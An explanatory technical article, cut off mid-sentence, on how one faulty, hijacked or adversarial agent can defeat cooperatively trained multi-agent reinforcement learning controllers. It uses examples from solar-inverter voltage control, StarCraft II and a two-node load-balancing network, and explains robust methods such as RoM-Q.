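# How one misbehaving agent can defeat a cooperative learned control policy, and what that means for power grids and communication networks

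## Shared objectives, central training and misbehaving agents

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several automatic controllers by trial and error to serve one goal together. Each controller acts on its own measurements, but all of them receive the same score, and a training program adjusts them over many simulated runs to raise it. Researchers have tried the method on video games, robot swarms, traffic lights, power grids and communication networks. In the last two, the devices are numerous and far apart. This training works on the assumption that every controller will keep doing its part after installation. But a device can break, an intruder can take it over, or a faulty sensor can send it wrong numbers, and the remaining controllers have learned to work only with controllers that work properly.

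### Inverters on a neighbourhood grid

In a neighbourhood where some roofs have solar panels, the voltage rises around noon, when the panels push more power into the local lines than the houses use, and falls in the evening, when demand is heavy. Grid rules usually require the voltage to stay within 5% of its nominal value, written as 0.95 to 1.05 "per unit". The panels feed the grid through inverters, which convert their direct current to alternating current. An inverter can also nudge the voltage up or down by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the share of alternating-current power that swings back and forth along the line without doing any work. Each node's voltage depends on the power flowing in and out at every other node, though distant nodes affect it less, so voltage control is a joint problem for the inverters.

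Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, turned this task into a public test problem, with simulated networks of 6, 22 and 38 inverters that take a new decision every three minutes. Engineers already had two ways of solving it. Optimal power flow computes the best settings for the whole network at once, but it needs an exact model of the grid and a lot of computing time. Droop control sets each inverter's reactive power from its local voltage by a fixed rule, which is quick and needs no communication but ignores the rest of the network. On the smallest network, all three approaches kept a hard-to-control node within limits, and the learned controllers wasted less power than droop control but more than optimal power flow. On the largest network in winter, the learned action went in the wrong direction,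 and both losses and voltage deviation grew. Nobody had tampered with the system, so a trained team can make such errors even when none of its members misbehaves.

In the vocabulary of the field, the controller of each inverter is an agent, and its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The observation here consists of the voltages and powers in the agent's region of the network. The action is a number, between −0.8 and 0.8 on the smallest network, that sets what fraction of its available reactive power the inverter supplies (if positive) or absorbs (if negative). After each step the simulator computes a reward:

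r = −(average voltage penalty over all nodes) − 0.1 × (average reactive power used)

The penalty grows as a node's voltage moves away from 1.00. Every agent receives the same penalty, so the objective is shared. An inverter at one end of the street scores badly when the voltage strays at the other end, even if its own voltage is good.

An action can have consequences many steps later, so training maximises a sum of rewards over time. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so with three-minute steps a reward five hours away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation is the discounted sum of rewards that the agents can expect from then on if they keep their current policies.

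### The standard model

Most researchers write such problems as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in the textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the system (every load, every panel's output, every voltage);
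- a set of actions for each agent, where the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) collects what all of them do in the same step;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- private observations oᵢ, one per agent, each a partial and possibly noisy view of the state;
- one reward function R(s, **a**) for the whole team;
- a discount factor γ, or a fixed number of steps.

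No agent has access to the state itself. Each relies on its history hᵢ, the record of its own past observations and actions, and its local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. Because the agents decide separately, the joint policy π is a product:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected discounted sum of shared rewards:

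J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The expectation E averages over starting states, chance events such as passing clouds, and any randomness in the actions, assuming that all n agents follow π. A high J(π) therefore means that the team performs well on average when every agent follows its trained policy. An operator cannot infer from it how the team would perform if one agent followed a different policy.

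Finding the best joint policy exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. The computation required grows polynomially with the size of the problem for a single controller with full information, but for a Dec-POMDP, as Amato explains, it grows in the worst case roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Practitioners therefore use samples to learn policies that are good but not necessarily optimal.

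### Training together, acting alone

The most popular way to learn these policies is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the training program can use information that the agents won't have once deployed. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action, occasionally a random one to explore. The program records all the observations and actions, the shared reward and often the true state. It uses these records to fit a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of the agents' actions, and then adjusts each policy to favour actions with higher estimated reward. This cycle repeats until performance levels off. The engineer then discards the critic and installs each policy on its own device, where it runs on local observations alone.

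Three methods recur in the research on misbehaving agents. One is MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. It gives each agent a critic that takes in the observations and actions of all agents, and a policy that takes in only the agent's own observation. Only the policies are used at run time.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO, which limits how much one update can change a policy. MAPPO trains with a value function that may use global information, and agents of the same kind usually share a single policy network. The value function is used only during training. Afterwards, each device runs its own copy of the shared policy.

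*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, in which each agent learns a score for each of its own actions. A mixing network with access to the global state combines these into a team score that never falls when an agent's score rises. The mixing network takes the critic's role and is used only in training. Afterwards, each agent takes the action with its own highest score.

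Discarding the critic or mixing network removes the only component that ever took in the whole team's behaviour. Keeping it would be of limited help. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that joint value estimates come from training in which every agent picks its best action, so they go wrong once an agent does not. Their experiments in the video game StarCraft II support this. When they used QMIX's mixing network to select the most harmful actions for one agent, the team's reward fell from 20 to 10.58, slightly below the 11.10 that random actions produced. A policy trained specifically to do harm reduced it to 9.39.

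### How an agent comes to misbehave

A misbehaving agent is one that departs from its trained policy, which can happen for several reasons. An inverter may have a fault, such as a power stage stuck at full absorption. Someone may hijack it and send it other set-points, the target values that a controller gives to a device. The controller may also be working correctly but acting on false data. If the meter reports 1.06 while the true voltage is 1.00, the inverter absorbs reactive power and drags a healthy voltage down. Deliberately falsifying measurements is called false data injection. An agent may also serve a different goal, for instance because its owner has retuned it to reduce wear on the hardware. *CuDA2* (2024) examines a hostile version of this, with "traitor" agents inside a cooperative team.

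The cause of the damage matters less to the other agents than where it enters the system. A broken sensor and a forged reading both alter observations, while a stuck power stage and a hijacker both alter actions. If the agents communicate, an attacker can also intercept and change their messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies this case. An altered message is another corrupted input for the recipient, but its source is harder to identify because the sender may not be at fault. *CuDA2* also lists attacks on the reward signal, which do their damage during training, before the policy is deployed.

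An attacker can do more damage than a random fault because it can wait for the worst moment. The extreme case is the Byzantine agent, which may do anything, including the worst possible thing. Researchers approximate that worst case in experiments by training an adversarial policy to lower the team's reward through the agent it controls. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead models partial misbehaviour, with altered actions drawn from a mixture, ε × (bad policy) + (1 − ε) × (trained policy). It sets ε to 0.2 when one agent misbehaves and 0.1 when all of them do. An agent with ε = 0.2 is far more constrained than a Byzantine one, so results for it do not establish how a team would cope with a Byzantine agent.

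### False readings against direct control

It might seem that an attacker who deceives an agent could do as much harm as one who controls it, or even more. For the same agent the second is impossible, by an argument that Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) set out for a single learner in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

Suppose the attacker can change what the agent observes but cannot touch its policy π. In the true situation s the agent receives a falsified version f(s), and so it draws its action from π(· | f(s)). From outside, this is exactly what one would see if the agent had correct readings and a different policy:

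π_f(· | s) = π(· | f(s))

Every falsification f thus amounts to swapping the trained policy for some other one. The reverse does not hold. If the trained policy never absorbs more than half of the available reactive power, whatever the meter shows, then no false reading will make the inverter absorb 80%, and a hijacker can simply order it. The deceiver picks the most harmful policy from a restricted set and the hijacker picks from all policies, so the hijacker's worst case is at least as bad:

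lowest J over all policies ≤ lowest J over all π_f

Lin and colleagues extend this to a team by holding the other agents' policies fixed and treating them as part of the environment.

The comparison holds only if both attackers have the same information and reach only the one agent. Otherwise, an attacker who can observe the whole grid could time false readings better than a hijacker with one local meter could time actions. On a real grid, false readings may well reach more than one agent. In the design of Wang and colleagues, the network's owner collects a region's measurements and sends the full set to every inverter there, so a single falsified feed would mislead several agents together and could do more damage than hijacking any one of them.

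An attacker who falsifies an agent's observations can do less than one who controls the agent directly, but how much less depends on the policy and on how large a falsification the attacker can get away with. In the StarCraft experiments, the two attacks did almost equal damage. Direct control of one of the five agents cut the team's reward by 10.65, and false observations cut it by 10.62. Either way, a team that had won nearly every game won none. The falsification was modest, on average a total change of 8.33 spread over 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. But a StarCraft agent picks from a short list of actions, and a well-chosen false input can trigger almost any of them. An inverter's policy has a continuous output and may be harder to steer, so the StarCraft result can't be assumed to hold for grids without a test.

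### Robustness and resilience

Two different questions arise once an agent misbehaves, and many papers use one word for both. Robustness is how much performance remains while the disturbance lasts. Resilience is how well performance recovers once it has ended. Li and colleagues give each a formula. Let u be a disturbance of observations, actions or the environment, drawn from a set U of possible ones:

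J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | start in an ordinary state s₀ and follow π while u acts ]

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ | start in the state s_u that u left behind and follow π undisturbed ]

Both expectations also average over the disturbances in U, and the second sum begins at the step where the policy resumes control from the disturbed state. If one inverter sticks at full absorption for an hour and the street's voltage sags to 0.93, robustness covers that hour and resilience covers the time after the repair. A team can have one without the other. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover from many different starting states but fail under persistent noise, and others that cope with continuous noise but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they rarely encountered one in training.

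The formulas leave out two things that matter to an operator. First, an average over U can look good even if one rare disturbance in it is ruinous, which is why work on deliberate attacks usually uses the worst case instead. Li and colleagues partly address this by including optimised attacks among their 13 kinds of disturbance. Second, the resilience formula has every agent, including the one that misbehaved, following π again from the first step. It therefore measures recovery after somebody has found and fixed the misbehaving inverter, and excludes the time that takes.

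## Why training on a shared objective leaves no margin for one bad agent

Cooperative training raises J(π), the expected discounted reward when all n agents follow the joint policy π. The team's safety against one bad agent depends on a different number. Suppose agent i abandons its trained policy and follows some other policy ρ while its teammates carry on as trained. Call the resulting expected reward J(ρ, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. The worst case is then

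W(π) = min over i, min over ρ, of J(ρ, π₋ᵢ)

The inner minimum is taken over every policy ρ that agent i could follow, and the outer minimum is taken over the agents, since some can do more damage than others. W(π) is never higher than J(π), because ρ could be agent i's trained policy. It can be far lower, and training does nothing to prevent that, because the objective does not include W(π).

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same double minimum for groups of k agents and find that the damage depends on which agents are taken over. In a simulated battle, an attacker took over 18 of a team's 144 agents and trained them to do as much harm as possible. The team's reward was about 731 when the 18 were picked at random and about 505 when a search algorithm chose them.

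Estimating W(π) takes no new theory, because finding the worst ρ while the teammates' policies are held fixed is an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed. Lin and colleagues trained their StarCraft adversary this way. Cooperative training does not include such runs, so the 38 inverters on the largest of the test grids described above would require 38 extra training runs, one per inverter. Each run yields only the most harmful policy the learning algorithm found, so the true worst case may be lower still.

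### Running lean or keeping a reserve

A one-step example shows what follows from leaving W(π) out. Two controllers share a load, and one of them must choose between running lean, with all its capacity in use, and keeping a reserve. The reward depends on what its partner does:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Run lean | 10 | −100 |
| Keep a reserve | 9 | 2 |

In cooperative training the partner always cooperates, so the comparison is 10 against 9 and the learned policy runs lean. Its worst case is −100, where the reserve would have given 2. If the partner misbehaves with probability p, the expected rewards are

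lean: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

reserve: 9(1 − p) + 2p = 9 − 7p

The reserve is better once p exceeds 1/103, or about 1%. More generally, a reserve that gives up c in normal operation and prevents a loss of L when the partner misbehaves is worth having once p exceeds c/(c + L). The worse the accident, the smaller the probability that justifies a reserve. Cooperative training in effect sets p to zero, and at p = 0 a reserve isn't worth having if it reduces normal performance at all.

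Training can produce a policy with no safety margin even when a policy with one has the same J(π), because the objective ranks the two equally. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) had two agents steer one robot across a grid with puddles. One agent moved it up or down, and the other moved it left or right. Each move earned a reward of −1, and stepping into a puddle earned −100. They compared Q-learning, which fills a table with the estimated future reward Q(s, **a**) of every action in every state, with a version that allows for a small chance of attack. When that version assumed a 0.1% probability of attack per state, the robot took a route that was no longer than the one from ordinary Q-learning but stayed farther from the puddles.

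Some training does leave a margin, by accident or by design. Most methods make the agents take occasional random actions, and a few account for this randomness when they estimate the value of a state, so a state next to a cliff gets a low value. Klima and colleagues tested one of these, Expected SARSA, on a single agent walking along a cliff, and under some attack rates it did about as well as their robust method. The robust method was clearly better in the two-agent puddle world. A designer can also write a margin into the reward. The voltage penalty of Wang and colleagues does this by rewarding the inverters for staying well inside the permitted band. But the penalty curve fixes the size of that margin, and nobody chose the curve based on how far a stuck inverter could push the voltage.

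### How the damage builds up

The one-step example ends after a single action, but on a grid or a network, a wrong action changes the state in which every agent acts next, and the damage accumulates. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced an identity that shows where the loss comes from.

Let V(s) be the value of state s under π, and let Q(s, **a**) be the value if the agents first take the joint action **a** and follow π from then on. The difference, A(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − V(s), is the advantage of **a**. If V(s) is 100 and a wrong set-point would bring the expected reward down to 70, the wrong set-point has an advantage of −30. The performance-difference identity is then

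J(ρ, π₋ᵢ) = J(π) + E[ A(s₀, **a**₀) + γA(s₁, **a**₁) + γ²A(s₂, **a**₂) + … ]

where the expectation is over runs in which agent i follows ρ. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves it in two pages. The gap between the two expected rewards equals the advantage of the first joint action plus γ times the gap from the next state onwards. That later gap splits in the same way, and so does the one after it, until only advantages remain. For agents with partial views, s has to include their histories as well as the physical state, because their actions depend on them.

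Grouping the terms by state gives the loss from misbehaviour:

J(π) − J(ρ, π₋ᵢ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d_ρ(s) × loss(s)

Here d_ρ(s) is the discounted share of time that the team spends in state s while agent i misbehaves, and loss(s) is the average of −A(s, **a**) in that state when agent i acts by ρ. The weights d_ρ describe the disturbed team, so using the trained team's weights instead would make the sum wrong, possibly by a lot. Suppose a harmful action causes a loss of 1 in an ordinary state and 100 close to an operating limit, and the trained team is close to the limit in one step out of a thousand. With the trained team's weights, the average loss per step is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1. If the misbehaving agent keeps the team close to the limit half of the time, the average is 50.5.

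Ordinary training does little to reduce the losses near the limit. Kakade and Langford complain that the usual objective is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states. If the team is near the limit in one step out of a thousand, even a much better response there barely changes J(π). *Muesli* (2021), a paper on policy optimisation, warns that performance can therefore fall if a state on which the policy did not train becomes more frequent. A misbehaving agent can make such states frequent on purpose.

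Several widely used training methods build this blind spot into their arithmetic. To judge a possible change of policy, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, average the advantages over the states that the old policy visits and ignore the fact that the new policy will visit others. They can do this safely because each update is small. They prove that the true reward falls short of the estimate by at most

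4εγ/(1 − γ)² × α²

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, and α measures the largest change in action probabilities in any state, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap at all). With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of α² is 39,600 × ε. For α = 0.001 the possible error is about 0.04 × ε, which is harmless. For α = 1 it is 39,600 × ε, and the guarantee is empty. The limit on MAPPO's updates serves a similar purpose. When an intruder takes over a device, its behaviour may change completely from one step to the next.

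A cooperatively trained team can lack a margin for one bad agent because the objective gives misbehaviour no weight and because the agents get little practice in the states that misbehaviour leads to. These two causes are hard to tell apart in large systems. They are easier to separate in a very small system, where random exploration can reach nearly every state.

### Two nodes with room for three tasks each

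Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, studied a network small enough to check by hand. Two connected nodes receive tasks at random. In each step a node may execute a task, off-load one to the other node, do both or do nothing. Each node can hold three tasks, and a fourth makes it overflow. The set-up is a stylised version of load balancing in computer networks and smart grids, much simpler than a real router with its queue of packets. These are the settings:

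| | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (tasks) | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a new task in each step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a step without overflow | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of executing a task | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of off-loading a task | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for an overflow | 100 | 100 |

The shared reward is the sum over both nodes. An episode lasts for 50 steps or until the first overflow. Each node has four possible loads and four possible actions, which gives 16 states, 16 joint actions and a Q-table with 256 entries. Nisioti and colleagues trained it for a million steps, with a random joint action in one step out of ten and a discount factor of 0.9, and repeated the experiment 40 times. No attacks took place during training. Each node's policy receives the loads of both nodes, so a missing measurement can't cause an overflow here.

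They give the best possible reward as 14 per step, or 700 per episode, which follows from the values in the table. Without an overflow, the two nodes together get a reward of 8 + 8 = 16 per step. Executing a task that arrives at node 2 subtracts 1. A task that arrives at node 1 would subtract 4 if node 1 executed it, but subtracts only 2 + 1 = 3 if node 1 off-loads it and node 2 executes it. Each node receives half a task per step on average, so the average deduction is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, which leaves 16 − 2 = 14.

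Q-learning found a policy that kept both nodes close to capacity but never let them overflow as long as nobody interfered. The policy keeps nodes full because delaying tasks reduces their total discounted cost. A node with one or two tasks can leave them for later without a penalty, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 3 incurred ten steps from now counts as only about 1. Tasks still waiting when the episode ends incur no cost.

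The lean policy saves at most 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12 points in an episode worth about 700, because at most three tasks can remain at each node. An overflow halfway through the episode loses about 458 points. The reward for that step falls from 14 to about −94, a loss of 108, and the 25 steps that no longer take place would have brought another 350. With c = 12 and L = 458, the rule c/(c + L) makes emptier nodes the better choice once misbehaviour would otherwise cause such an overflow in more than about 2.5% of episodes. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that emptier nodes would prevent the overflow altogether, but it shows how little the lean policy gains for the risk it takes.

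Lack of experience does not explain the choice. The pair overflowed during early training, until after about 200,000 steps it had learned to avoid it, so the Q-table contained information about how bad an overflow is. The fault lies in how Q-learning uses the table. After each step it updates the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, **a**) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, **a**) + α × [ r + γV(s′) ]

where α is now the learning rate (0.01 in this experiment), r is the reward and s′ is the next state. V(s′), the value of the next state, is simply the highest entry in the table for that state:

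V(s′) = max over **a** of Q(s′, **a**)

This formula assumes that both nodes will choose the best actions in s′ and in every later state. Two nearly full nodes are safe under that assumption. The random actions taken during training do not change this, because the maximum uses only the value of the best actions. QMIX's joint value estimates have the same weakness at a much larger scale.

### One captured node

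To test the trained policies, Nisioti and colleagues let an adversary take over one node with probability δ at each step. The adversary has access to the loads and a learned Q-table. It picks the combination of node and action with the lowest Q-value, assuming that the other node responds as well as it can and that normal operation resumes afterwards.

Against the Q-learning policy, the adversary mostly used one node to fill up the other. It took over node 1 when node 1 had few tasks, and node 2 when node 1 had many. For example, node 2 might hold three tasks when the captured node 1 off-loads one more to it. If a new task also arrives, which happens with probability 0.5, node 2 ends up with 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4 tasks and overflows, even if it executes one in the same step. Node 2 followed its trained policy, but that policy was safe only while node 1 refrained from off-loading at the wrong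 moment.

In the performance-difference identity, the loss is concentrated in the states with full nodes. Undisturbed operation earns a discounted reward of about 14/(1 − 0.9) = 140. A step with an overflow yields 8 − 100 = −92 before other penalties and ends the episode, so causing an overflow has an advantage of about −230. In an empty network, one captured step can't cause an overflow and loses a few points at most. The Q-learning policy already keeps the team in the states where a single wrong action loses the most reward, so the adversary doesn't have to bring it there.

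Once δ passed 0.1, the Q-learning policy's reward dropped drastically against all three adversaries, which Nisioti and colleagues had derived from three different Q-tables. The results also varied more between repetitions. At δ = 0.1, a full episode contains five attacked steps on average, and 99.5% of full episodes contain at least one. The policy therefore seems to have mostly survived isolated attacks, presumably because an overflow also requires a nearly full node and often an unlucky arrival. The 0.1 threshold depends on the capacities and arrival rates in this test, so it can't be applied to other networks.

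This adversary also falls short of the worst case W(π) because it looks only one step ahead. It sometimes executed tasks because doing so immediately lowered the score, even though it also emptied a node. An adversary that plans further ahead, like the trained one in the StarCraft experiments, would not waste a step this way. However, this adversary can switch between the two nodes from one step to the next, which a single faulty device can't do.

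### Putting the worst case into the update

If the fault lies in V(s′), the obvious remedy is to compute V(s′) differently. An older algorithm, minimax-Q, does this for games between two opponents. Littman published it in 1994. It splits the agents in advance into defenders D and adversaries K and values a state by what the defenders can guarantee:

V(s′) = max over π_D, min over **a**_K, of Σ π_D(**a**_D | s′) × Q(s′, **a**_K, **a**_D)

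The sum runs over the defenders' actions **a**_D. They choose a policy π_D, possibly a random mixture of actions, and the adversaries reply with whatever action **a**_K is worst for it. In a real network nobody knows beforehand which node will misbehave. Nisioti and colleagues therefore add one more minimum, over all possible sets C of K captured agents, and call the result RoM-Q, for robust multi-agent Q-learning:

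V(s′) = min over C, max over π₋C, min over **a**_C, of Σ π₋C(**a**₋C | s′) × Q(s′, **a**_C, **a**₋C)

It is easiest to read from the right:

- Q(s′, **a**_C, **a**₋C) is the table's current estimate of future reward if the captured agents do **a**_C and all the others do **a**₋C.
- The sum averages this estimate over the actions that the others' policy π₋C may produce.
- The minimum over **a**_C finds the captured agents' most harmful reply to that policy.
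- The maximum over π₋C finds the policy that does best against this reply.
- The minimum over C finds the set of agents whose capture leaves the least reward.

In the two-node network with one adversary, C is either node 1 or node 2. For each case, the algorithm chooses probabilities for the other node's four actions to maximise v, the lowest average Q-value the captured node can cause. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. RoM-Q solves two linear programs in each training step and keeps the lower v, whereas minimax-Q solves one.

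Training doesn't need to include an attack. The table already contains the harm that a wrong action would do, and the new V(s′) passes that harm back to the actions that lead to vulnerable states. An action that leaves node 2 full now scores badly because node 1 might off-load next. In the lean-or-reserve example, the same rule compares −100 with 2 and keeps the reserve.

The paper's displayed formula puts the choice of **a**_C before the maximum, which would let the defenders see the adversary's action before they respond. The pseudocode and the comparison with minimax-Q use the order given here. This order still puts the maximum after the choice of C, so the defenders can use a different policy for each set of captured agents, as if they knew which agents had been captured. In operation they have to act without knowing this, so the value they can guarantee may be lower than the one RoM-Q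 computes.

Minimax-Q keeps the nodes at low and medium loads, but leaves a node idle when it holds a single task. RoM-Q makes both nodes execute tasks often, even at a load of one. Nisioti and colleagues then attacked all three policies at every step, using the adversary derived from RoM-Q's table. Under Q-learning, the nodes overflowed often, mostly node 2. They overflowed less under Minimax-Q, but still far more than under RoM-Q, which kept them within capacity most of the time. RoM-Q earned the highest reward under attack across the adversaries and attack probabilities tested.

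Without attacks, minimax-Q and RoM-Q earned slightly less than Q-learning. The difference is small because of the network's settings. If node 1 executed all its own tasks instead of off-loading them, the average cost would rise from 2 to 2.5 and the reward would fall from 14 to 13.5 per step, a loss of less than 4%. The same protection would reduce the reward more in a network where using spare capacity has a higher cost.

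Whether that price is worth paying depends on how likely misbehaviour is, and RoM-Q has no place for this number. It computes V(s′) as if an attack on the most vulnerable agent were certain. In the lean-or-reserve example it would keep the reserve even if p were one in a million, when running lean is the better choice on average. Klima and colleagues (Bloembergen and Kaisers worked on both papers) had earlier taken a middle way. For two agents with attack probability ϰ, they use

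V(s′) = (1 − ϰ) × best case + (ϰ/2) × worst case for agent 1 + (ϰ/2) × worst case for agent 2

where each worst case lets one agent do its most harmful action while the other responds as well as possible. With ϰ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and as ϰ rises, the robot in the puddle world takes longer and safer routes. The operator has to guess ϰ, but a wrong guess did not ruin the result: policies trained for an attack probability of 10% still beat the ordinary methods in most tests with other probabilities. The weak point is the assumption that an attack is equally likely to hit either agent. A deliberate attacker would go for the more vulnerable one, which is the case that RoM-Q covers.

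### From two nodes to many

Nisioti and colleagues presented RoM-Q at a workshop on reinforcement learning in games, and their evidence consists of this one toy network with one adversary. Its size is no accident. RoM-Q solves one linear program in every training step for each way of choosing K adversaries among N agents, and the number of ways is

N! / (K! × (N − K)!)

The paper instead gives N!/(K − N)!, which is wrong because for two nodes and one adversary it requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. The correct count for that case is 2. For 38 inverters, the count is 38 with one adversary and 8,436 with three. Li and colleagues' work on vulnerable agents considers 100 adversaries among 1,000 agents, which gives a count of about 6 × 10¹³⁹.

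A single bad agent requires only N linear programs, which would be manageable, but the size of the table is a greater obstacle. Nodes like these have four loads and four actions each, so a table for N nodes needs 16ᴺ entries, which is 256 for two nodes and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The linear programs also grow exponentially, because each needs a probability for every joint action of the remaining agents. A system the size of a real grid needs neural networks in place of the table, and RoM-Q then loses the thorough exploration that made the two-node result so clear.

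Li and colleagues prove that choosing the most harmful group of agents is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the worst group quickly in every case. They approximate it by training a value function that predicts the damage without training a new adversary for each group, and then picking the agents one after another. On two simulated tasks, the predictions had correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 with the results of actual attacks. This helps an engineer find the weak spots of a trained team, but it does not make the team more robust.

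*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) later tested RoM-Q on larger problems, comparing it with several other methods on six StarCraft II tasks and on a swarm of ten small robots that had to gather in one place. RoM-Q coped with the disturbances it had met in training, but newly trained worst-case adversaries easily defeated it. The researchers' explanation is that there are too many possible adversaries to practise against each one for long, so the ones in training stay weak. Training took about one and a half times as long as for the undefended method in StarCraft and four times as long for the robots. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune RoM-Q to its best. They still found it substantially better than the undefended MADDPG on real robots, although the adversary misled one or several of them. Later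 methods train against learned adversaries more efficiently or, like *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), treat the misbehaving agent's identity as an unknown in a game.

In the StarCraft tests, the original tasks became impossible to win once the adversary controlled one unit, whatever the other units did, so no training method could have helped. The experimenters had to give the team additional units before they could compare the defences.

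## How one agent's misbehaviour reaches the others

When an agent misbehaves, the team loses that agent's contribution, and the misbehaviour can also make the other agents do worse. After training, each teammate j in the standard model follows a fixed policy πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ), which the misbehaving agent cannot alter. But it can change the state so that the teammate's usual actions have worse results. It can also change what enters the teammate's history hⱼ, through the teammate's sensors or through messages, so that the fixed policy produces different actions. If the team is still learning, the misbehaving agent can also change the policy itself.

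One agent's misbehaviour can reach the others through four channels: the shared state, the teammates' observations, messages and learning. A single fault can spread through several of them at once. An inverter stuck at full absorption pulls down the voltage at its neighbours' nodes and feeds unusual readings to their controllers. Most of the evidence on these channels comes from video games and other simulators, with one test on small robots.

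### A worse state for everyone

Lin and colleagues started this line of research in 2020 with the StarCraft II experiments described earlier. Falsifying one unit's observations cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. Each side had two Stalkers and three Zealots. The experimenters always disturbed one of the Stalkers, while its four teammates followed their trained policies.

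The attack altered the Stalker's inputs until its own network chose the action that the trained harmful policy recommended. Much of the effect depended on which action the attack made the Stalker take. When the experimenters used a simpler method that only pushed the Stalker away from its preferred action, the team still won 28.7% of its games. A false reading does little harm if it leads to an action about as good as the original one.

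In replays, the Stalker left its team at the start and hid until the other four were almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy and usually died. Its teammates, which had learned to fight five against five, had to fight four against five. They could follow their policies perfectly and still lose, because they were acting in a much worse state.

Random actions by the Stalker were enough to produce most of this loss. They lowered the team's reward by 8.9 points, compared with 10.6 for the most harmful policy, and the team won only 3.4% of 500 games. A broken unit is therefore nearly as harmful as a hostile one in this task. But Lin and colleagues did not run games with the Stalker removed, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from missing its firepower and how much from any further harm it did to the others. With two evenly matched sides of five, losing one unit's firepower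 may be enough to lose the battle.

In their work on vulnerable agents, Li and colleagues studied a larger team, a simulated service of 100 taxis, and mapped how much each taxi's expected reward falls when one taxi misbehaves. Taxis to the left of the misbehaving one lost most. The researchers attribute this to the misbehaving taxi blocking their way to the centre, where most ride requests arise. However, the map shows estimates from a learned value function, and the published formula includes the share of taxis that misbehave but not which taxi it is. Blocking is therefore a plausible explanation of the pattern, but the map does not measure it.

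### Teammates in unfamiliar situations

A trained network tends to give sensible outputs for inputs that resemble its training data, but an agent that behaves strangely can expose its teammates' networks to inputs that do not. It can do this through its actions alone, without anyone tampering with a sensor, so the readings its teammates receive are still accurate.

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues tested this on three small teams trained with MADDPG or QMIX. In the navigation task, three agents must cover three landmarks. In the deception task, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an opponent tries to infer it from their positions. The third task is a StarCraft battle between two groups of three marines. The table gives the results when one agent misbehaves at every step. Its fourth column gives ranges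 across four ways of misbehaving, each with and without access to the agents' policies, and its last column gives the loss for one of the four.

| Task | Training method | Undisturbed | One agent misbehaves | Loss of team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (landmarks occupied) | MADDPG | 1.61 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 33% |
| Deception (distance to target) | MADDPG | 0.16 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 85% to 86.6% |
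| StarCraft (games won) | QMIX | 95.5% | 0% | 84% to 89.6% |

The navigation figures are indirect evidence that the harm spread. An agent can occupy only one landmark at a time. Even if the misbehaving agent had previously occupied one at every step, its teammates must have covered the other 0.61 on average. When the attacker had access to the policies, all four ways of misbehaving reduced the team's total to between 0.49 and 0.57, so the teammates must have covered fewer landmarks than before. They may have collided with the misbehaving agent, which would be damage through the shared state, or they may have chosen worse actions.

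Replays suggest that at least some of the other agents chose worse actions. In one replay, the misbehaving agent moved away from a landmark just before a teammate reached one, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. In the deception task, by contrast, the misbehaving agent's partner failed to react when the agent left its post. The partner stayed at the target, although this could reveal the target.

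One of the four ways of misbehaving aimed directly at the teammates' reactions. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to maximise

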